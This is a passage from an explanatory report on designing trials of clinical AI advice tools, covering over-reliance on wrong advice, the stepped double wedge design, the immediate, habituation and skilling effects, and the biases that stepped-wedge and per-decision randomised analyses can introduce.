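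The model cannot represent a reversal or an update. Because *u* is the same for both kinds of advice, it also cannot describe a user who is unusually good at telling them apart. A fuller version would give each user a separate value of *u* for each kind of advice, and would count only cases in which the user first reached a different answer alone.

### Ten wrong answers per user

Suppose an early live evaluation has 20 users with 100 cases each, more than most of the studies above achieved. If 10% of the advice is wrong, each user sees only ten wrong recommendations. For a user who follows five of them, the estimated rate of following wrong advice is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%.

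A change in how often a user follows wrong advice is even harder to detect. If the wrong advice is spread evenly, each user receives it in five cases in each half of the study. If a user's true rate of following it rises from 30% in the first half to 70% in the second, a standard test (Fisher's exact test) would detect this large change in only about 15% of such users.

Pooling the users gives 100 wrong recommendations in each half, enough for a good chance of detecting an average change of about 20 percentage points. A hierarchical model, like those used for surgeons, could combine the users while allowing them to differ. But it would give little information about which individuals had become over-reliant, and its estimate of the start of the curve would still be imprecise, because everyone's first ten cases together include only 20 wrong recommendations. If users followed six of those,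 the starting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

Reviewers also have to decide which advice was wrong, and small mistakes can greatly distort the results. The study would have 1,800 correct recommendations and 200 wrong ones. If reviewers mislabelled just 5% of the correct ones as wrong, 90 of the 290 recommendations labelled wrong would be right. Users who followed 95% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice would then appear to follow 64% of wrong advice.

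Researchers cannot deliberately add errors to advice about real patients. They can add them to simulated cases, but users who see frequent errors may become warier than they would be at work. Each user would need 500 cases to see 50 natural errors, and the developer might well update the tool in the meantime.

The same study would have 90 correct recommendations for each user, so it could track fairly precisely how users' acceptance of good advice grows. It would therefore measure any increase in the tool's benefit much better than any increase in its harm.

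## A trial design that separates first use from repeated use

A learning curve from an early live evaluation shows how people change as they use a tool, but not how they would have performed over the same months without it. A randomised trial can supply that comparison. To separate the effect of having the tool today from the effect of having used it before, the trial also needs people working at the same time who have different histories of use. Wang and Baiocchi proposed such a design in July 2026.

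### How existing trials handle repeated use

In all 274 trials in their review, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 examined whether its effect changed with exposure or carried over after people lost access to it. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. An AI research tool first classified each trial, and Wang checked its classifications by hand. She changed the entry on repeated use for 36 trials, so the figure of 51 depends on some difficult judgements.

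In 189 of the trials, researchers randomised people, and in most of these trials each person had either the algorithm throughout or no algorithm at all. This design gives a sound estimate of the average effect, but that average combines every use from the first to the last. In another 52 trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so the same person saw the algorithm's advice for only some cases. If people's behaviour depends on what they have seen before, even the average effect estimated from this second design can be wrong.

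### Four effects

The share of correct decisions that a group of clinicians would make on their *t*-th case may depend on whether they have the tool for that case and whether they had it for all the earlier ones.

| Average result | Earlier cases | Case *t* |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Without the tool | Without the tool |
| *F* | Without the tool | With the tool |
| *A* | With the tool | With the tool |
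| *W* | With the tool | Without the tool |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing these results:

- **Global effect:** τ = *A* − *N*. This is the difference between always having the tool and never having it.
- **Immediate effect:** δ = *F* − *N*. This is what the tool does for someone who uses it for the first time on case *t*.
- **Habituation effect:** Δ = *A* − *F*. This is the difference that earlier use makes to someone who has the tool now.
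- **Skilling effect:** λ = *W* − *N*. This is the difference that earlier use makes to someone who no longer has the tool, which is what the Polish study of unaided colonoscopy tried to measure.

Adding the immediate and habituation effects gives (*F* − *N*) + (*A* − *F*) = *A* − *N*, so τ = δ + Δ.

The split between immediate and habituation effects comes from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019). One of its examples is a programme that sent American households a monthly report on their energy use. Households cut their consumption after the first report, but the effect shrank greatly after a few more.

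All four effects can vary with *t*, and the immediate effect may change just because clinicians gain general experience or see different patients. Clinicians may have adapted to the tool even if it raises accuracy by 8 percentage points on both the first case and case 200. If a first-time user would gain only 3 points on case 200, because clinicians now do better alone, earlier use must account for the other 5.

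### When first use and repeated use pull in opposite directions

Two tools with the same global effect can need opposite remedies. Suppose each raises accuracy by 3 points after six months. The first has an immediate effect of −4 points and a habituation effect of +7, so it misleads new users, who later learn to use it well. Evaluators would probably have rejected it after a short study. Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training before clinicians use such a tool on patients, or a redesign that makes it easier to learn.

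The second tool helps at once, with an immediate effect of +8, but then loses part of that benefit to a habituation effect of −5. Refresher training or showing the advice only for cases where it is most useful might help. If the habituation effect were −11, the tool would do net harm, although an early study would still have shown a benefit.

The benefit may have faded because users began to accept wrong advice or because they began to ignore right advice, and a negative habituation effect alone can't distinguish the two. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users, but measuring how often they make each error would give more direct evidence.

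### Staggered starts and staggered stops

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns people to groups. Some groups have the tool throughout the trial and some never have it. Others start without it and gain it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. The table shows a version with four periods.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | People, out of 89 |
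|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool | 13 |
| Never assisted | – | – | – | – | 16 |
| Starts in period 2 | – | Tool | Tool | Tool | 11 |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | Tool | Tool | 11 |
| Starts in period 4 | – | – | – | Tool | 13 |
| Stops in period 2 | Tool | – | – | – | 8 |
| Stops in period 3 | Tool | Tool | – | – | 8 |
| Stops in period 4 | Tool | Tool | Tool | – | 9 |

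In period 3, two groups have always had the tool so far: the always-assisted group and the people who will lose it in period 4. Similarly, the never-assisted group and the people who will start in period 4 have not yet had it. The estimates for period 3 are then simple differences between averages:

- **τ:** people who have always had the tool so far, minus people who have not yet had it.
- **δ:** people who start in period 3, minus people who have not yet had it.
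- **Δ:** people who have always had the tool so far, minus people who start in period 3.
- **λ:** people who stop in period 3, minus people who have not yet had it.

Because everyone works in the same period, a change in the patients or a general rise in skill affects both sides of each comparison. In Wang and Baiocchi's mathematics, a period is a single decision, but in a hospital it would more likely be a month. δ would then describe the first month of use rather than the first case. Excluding an induction period like the one in the AI Consult rollout from the analysis would make this problem worse, because that period contains the first uses that δ is meant to measure.

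The last column applies Wang and Baiocchi's formula for group sizes to a trial with 89 people, the median size in their review. This "minimax" formula minimizes the worst-case combined error of the four estimates. The never-assisted group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it. The groups that stop are the smallest because their results after stopping are used only to estimate the skilling effect.

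With numbers like these, the estimate of the skilling effect would be very imprecise. If each person made 28 decisions, seven in each period, the estimate for period 3 would compare 56 decisions by 8 people with 203 decisions by 29 people. With about 60% of decisions correct, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, even if everyone were equally skilled. Averaging the estimates for periods 2 to 4 would reduce the margin to about 8 points, which is still larger than the 6-point fall that worried the Polish researchers.

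### A worked example of growing agreement

Wang and Baiocchi show how these effects arise using a simple model in which automation bias develops with use. A clinician makes yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The clinician's decisions match the AI's in 60% of cases when the clinician hasn't seen its advice. Agreement rises by 10 percentage points on first use and by a further 20 points with long use.

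The clinician is right when they agree with a correct AI or disagree with a wrong one. If agreement is *Q* and the AI's accuracy is μ, the clinician's accuracy is *Q*μ + (1 − *Q*)(1 − μ). The table gives the results for 100 cases.

| | Agrees with the AI | Right, agreeing | Right, disagreeing | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 60 | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| First use | 70 | 63 | 3 | 66 |
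| After long use | 90 | 81 | 1 | 82 |

The immediate effect is therefore 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08, the habituation effect is 0.82 − 0.66 = 0.16, and the global effect is 0.24. Two-thirds of the benefit comes from the clinician's growing tendency to agree with the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. The clinician's decisions match six of the ten wrong recommendations when the clinician doesn't see them, seven on first use, and nine after long use. A positive habituation effect therefore does not prove that users have become better at judging the advice.

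More agreement raises accuracy here because the clinician in the model is equally likely to agree with right and wrong advice. The AI is then right in 90% of their disagreements, so every ten extra agreements correct nine errors and introduce one. This would not be true of a specialist who is more accurate than the AI, because the AI would be wrong in most of their disagreements. Agreeing more often would then lower the specialist's accuracy, even though the AI is still right 90% of the time overall.

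Researchers can check which kind of agreement has grown by dividing each effect by the rise in agreement that produced it. In the worked example, this gives 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 for first use and 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 for long use. Each extra agreement is worth the same as before, so the clinician agrees more often but is no more selective about when to agree. If 29 of the 30 extra agreements after long use had been with right advice and one with wrong advice, the ratio would have risen to (29 − 1)/30, or 0.93. Wang and Baiocchi call this ratio a conditional effect. The calculation is valid only if seeing the advice never makes clinicians reject an answer they would otherwise have given.

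### Why randomising each decision can mislead

Suppose researchers test the same AI in a trial where a coin toss decides, for each case, whether the clinician sees its advice. The model includes a running measure of recent exposure, which is 0 for someone who has never had the tool and approaches 1 for someone who always has it. In this trial, the measure settles at about one half. The clinician's agreement with the AI therefore rises only half as much as it would in the long run with constant use. It reaches 80% of assisted cases, which gives an accuracy of 0.74 in those cases. Accuracy without the tool is still 0.58, so the estimated benefit is 0.16, while the true benefit of always having the tool is 0.24.

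In this model, if a share *p* of decisions is assisted, a long trial of this kind estimates δ + *p*Δ. Enrolling more people does not remove the error. Assisting 90% of decisions would raise the estimate to 0.22 but leave few unassisted decisions for comparison.

The length of the trial also matters. If the clinician gets about halfway to full habituation in seven assisted cases, a trial that randomizes each of 28 decisions per person would estimate a benefit of about 0.13. The true average benefit of constant assistance over those 28 decisions would be about 0.19. The long-run effect is 0.24, so roughly half of the trial's shortfall comes from randomizing each case and half from stopping early.

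The trial can also overstate the benefit of constant use. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of alert fatigue, people follow the AI less after discovering that it was wrong, and someone who sees its advice in only half of cases sees half as many mistakes. With the same AI and a similar sensitivity to past exposure, the overstatement is less than one percentage point, because only a tenth of the advice is wrong. In their model of calibrated reliance, experience teaches people to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The long-run benefit is then 0.28, but the trial estimates 0.18.

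All three models leave out any effect of earlier use on unassisted decisions, including the weaker control-group performance that Budzyń and colleagues suspected in colonoscopy trials.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) raised the problem earlier, using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In that trial, a single judge saw a computer-generated risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for the others. Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who sees scores for only some defendants might largely ignore them, to treat everyone consistently.

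They compare two ways of dividing the same cases between two identical judges. Either each judge sees the score for half of their cases, or one judge sees it for all cases and the other for none. Suppose a judge's chance of following a score they see rises linearly from 30% to 70% as the share of their cases with a visible score rises from zero to all. Judges who see the score for half of their cases would then follow it in half of those cases. If following it every time would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points, the first arrangement would show an effect of 10 points and the second 14.

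The first arrangement can also overstate the effect. In another of Raji and Liu's models, judges have a limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings and follow them less as the warnings become more frequent. Judges who see the score half the time receive fewer warnings, so they are more likely to follow each one than if they always saw the score. Clinicians at a hospital with few intensive care beds might respond to deterioration alerts in the same way.

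The researchers who ran the Dane County trial tested for carryover between cases and found none. Raji and Liu argue that this test could not have detected carryover that depends on the long-run proportion of cases with a score. The test reshuffled the order of cases with and without a score but kept that proportion the same, and a judge who responds to the proportion would behave similarly under any order.

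In Raji and Liu's simulations with the trial's data, changing how the judges saw the scores altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. Raji and Liu generated the judges' responses from their own models, so the simulations show how large the error could be but don't measure the error in the actual trial.

### How many people the design needs

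A trial that randomises each decision is biased, but it has a major advantage because each person provides both assisted and unassisted decisions, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. In the stepped double wedge, these differences add random error. Fewer people also contribute to the stepped double wedge's estimate of the global effect as time passes. In the four-period example, 70 of the 89 people contribute in period 2, but only 29 do in period 4, when the long-run effect is easiest to see.

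Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to find when the double wedge estimates the average global effect with less overall error, measured by root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. The table shows roughly how many people the trial needs before the double wedge does better. Carryover is the largest change in agreement that past exposure could produce in each model. In the alert fatigue model, this change is a decrease.

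| Carryover | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Calibrated reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 175 | 5,827 | Better at every size tested |
| 0.10 | 833 | Worse at every size tested | 260 |
| 0.05 | 3,678 | Worse at every size tested | 1,247 |

Halving the carryover halves the bias to be avoided, but random error falls only with the square root of the number of people, so the trial needs about four times as many people. The median trial has 89 people, which is below every threshold in the automation bias column. The thresholds also depend on how much people differ and how many decisions each person makes, so a planner would have to repeat the simulation with local figures.

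The thresholds apply only to the global effect. A trial that randomises each decision cannot separate the other three effects without assuming a particular model of behaviour, so researchers might accept a larger error in τ to learn about those effects.

Researchers who have few clinicians and don't need to study the effect of withdrawing the tool could use a simpler trial, in which each clinician either always or never has it. Every clinician then contributes to the estimate of the global effect in every period. In the first period, the global and immediate effects are the same, because nobody has used the tool before. If the immediate effect stays constant, any later change in the global effect is due to habituation. That assumption is doubtful over a year in which the clinicians or their patients change, but it may be reasonable over a few weeks.

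### Ordinary stepped-wedge trials

Hospitals already run stepped-wedge trials, in which sites such as wards or clinics adopt an intervention at randomly chosen times until all of them have it. This design suits a hospital that plans to introduce a tool everywhere but can train only a few wards at a time.

The standard analysis assumes that the intervention reaches its full effect at once and then stays constant. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that if the effect instead changes with exposure time (the time since a site adopted the intervention), the estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time. The weights add to one, but some can be negative.

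For example, suppose a trial has five periods and equal numbers of sites adopt a tool in each period after the first. If a site's results in any two periods have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the weights below. The other columns show the benefits of two invented tools, in percentage points.

| Period of use | Weight | Benefit grows steadily | Benefit arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 8 | 0 |
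| Second | 0.30 | 12 | 0 |
| Third | −0.05 | 16 | 10 |
| Fourth | −0.15 | 20 | 20 |
| True average | | 14 | 7.5 |
| Standard estimate | | 7.0 | −3.5 |

The first tool appears to have a smaller effect than it had in any period. The second never does harm, but the analysis makes it look harmful.

This happens because the analysis has to separate the tool's effect from changes that would have occurred anyway. Late in the trial, few sites are still without the tool, so the analysis also compares new adopters with long-standing users. If the long-standing users have kept improving because of the tool, the analysis counts part of that improvement as a general trend and subtracts it. Surgeons, radiologists or nurses who are still learning a tool would show this kind of continued improvement.

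Two trials of the same tool could also produce different results merely because they introduced it on different schedules, as *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (2026) points out.

Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating a separate effect for each exposure time, then reporting either the average or the effect after the longest exposure. They reanalysed an Australian trial in which hospital wards lost their weekend physiotherapy and similar services at staggered times. The standard analysis estimated that patients stayed about 12% longer without these services. With separate effects for each exposure time, the average increase was about 26%, and the increase after the longest exposure was about 34%.

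The more flexible analysis is less precise. Halkiewicz and Alexeev (2026), in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects*, cite a finding that it commonly requires 1.5 to 3 times as many participants for the same statistical power. They also calculated when variation in the effect between exposure times makes the standard analysis unreliable. In a typical balanced trial analysed with a fixed effect for each site, a standard deviation of about 12% of the effect that the trial was planned to detect can mean that a 95% confidence interval contains the true average only 90% of the time. For a planned effect of 10 percentage points, that is a standard deviation of 1.2 points, far less than in either invented example.

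Testing whether the effect is constant offers little protection against a misleading confidence interval. In a tuberculosis trial that Halkiewicz and Alexeev examined, such a test would have had only a 37% chance of detecting variation large enough to halve the interval's coverage.

A better remedy is to keep some sites without the intervention until the trial ends. In a trial with 24 sites and five periods, holding back four sites reduced the variance of the flexible estimate from 2.27 to 1.52 times that of the standard one. The never-assisted group in the stepped double wedge serves the same purpose.

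Even with such a group, an ordinary stepped wedge has no staggered stops and cannot measure the skilling effect. Exposure time is also measured by site, not by clinician, so researchers studying learning still need a count of each clinician's cases.

### Contact between colleagues

Wang and Baiocchi assume in their estimates that one clinician's use of the tool does not affect another's decisions. This is likely to be false for colleagues who share an office. The ripple effect that one Kenyan clinician described, for example, would make the tool seem less useful than it is.

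Competition for resources can have the opposite effect. If an alert helps one doctor's patient get the last intensive care bed, another doctor's patient may have to wait. The tool then appears to help more than it would if every doctor had it.

Randomising whole sites avoids most of this contact, but a four-period double wedge has eight groups, so Penda's 16 clinics would provide only two per group. Patients also differed greatly between those clinics. Wang and Baiocchi leave a whole-site version of the design to future work.

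Randomising clinicians also takes more administration than randomising patients. A hospital can show advice only for patients with even record numbers, but a double wedge needs software that tracks where each clinician is in their own schedule. Patients who see several clinicians may receive a mixture of assisted and unassisted care, which the analysis must account for.

### Taking a useful tool away

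Staggered stops require some clinicians to give up a tool that may be helping their patients. This is easier to justify while the benefit is uncertain, as it was for the Australian weekend services. *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* (Haines, Bowles and colleagues, 2017) reports how researchers removed those services from 12 wards at two hospitals in random order. Staff could still request weekend care for individual patients who met preset criteria. The researchers later introduced a redesigned service on the same wards, except one that had closed.

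According to *Understanding Health Professional Responses to Service Disinvestment*, the research team held focus groups where staff could discuss their worries and hear about the safety measures. The hospitals moved the staff who had provided the weekend care to other areas.

A similar safeguard for an AI tool could be to run the software in the background and show its most urgent warnings to a second clinician. That would protect patients, but the unassisted condition would no longer be fully unassisted. Researchers could instead measure unaided performance on stored scans or written cases, where mistakes harm nobody, though people may concentrate harder during a test than on an ordinary day.

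A fall in performance just after withdrawal could have several causes. Haines and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have needed time to adapt when a service disappeared. A radiologist who loses an AI tool may likewise be slow for a week because the screen looks different, but may also have stopped searching carefully or lost an ability. Later results from the groups that stop early would help distinguish disruption from a lost ability, since only disruption should pass quickly. Wang and Baiocchi's basic estimate uses only the first period after withdrawal, so researchers would have to analyse the later periods separately.

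The design also assumes that clinicians do not change their behaviour because they expect a switch. Those who know they will lose the tool next month may start practising without it, which would make both habituation and skilling harder to interpret.

A skilling effect can be negative even when people have gained skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with or without access to AI, then alone again. Between the first and last stages, those who never had AI improved by 1.95 correct answers a minute, and those who could use it cheaply improved by 1.32. The skilling effect would be −0.63, although both groups improved. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it illustrates how AI might slow a trainee's learning without making the trainee worse.

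### Tools that change during the trial

Wang and Baiocchi limit their proposal to algorithms that give a single recommendation and stay the same throughout the trial. Many language models meet neither condition, because their answers depend on how the user phrases a question and developers often replace or adjust the models.

The trial can handle an update to the tool if everyone receives it at the same time. If a new version arrives at the start of period 3, clinicians who have always had the tool and those just starting will use the same version, so comparing them still shows the effect of earlier use. But the experienced group may have habits suited to the old version's errors, so the habituation effect may turn negative at first and recover later.

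If a model adapts to each user by remembering their preferences, a doctor with six months of use has a different tool from one who starts today, so the habituation effect combines changes in the doctor with changes in the software. Researchers could separate these effects by erasing the stored memory for a random half of the experienced users and comparing their results with those of the other half.

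Free-text answers also make agreement hard to count, because one answer may contain a correct diagnosis and an unsuitable drug. But the four effects compare results rather than agreement, so a panel could rate each patient's care without deciding whether the doctor had followed the model.

Withdrawal may be the weakest part of a trial of language models, because a clinician who loses access to the hospital's model can open a public chatbot on a phone. Clinicians in the groups that stop, and perhaps in the group that never starts, would then be using another AI that the trial does not record.
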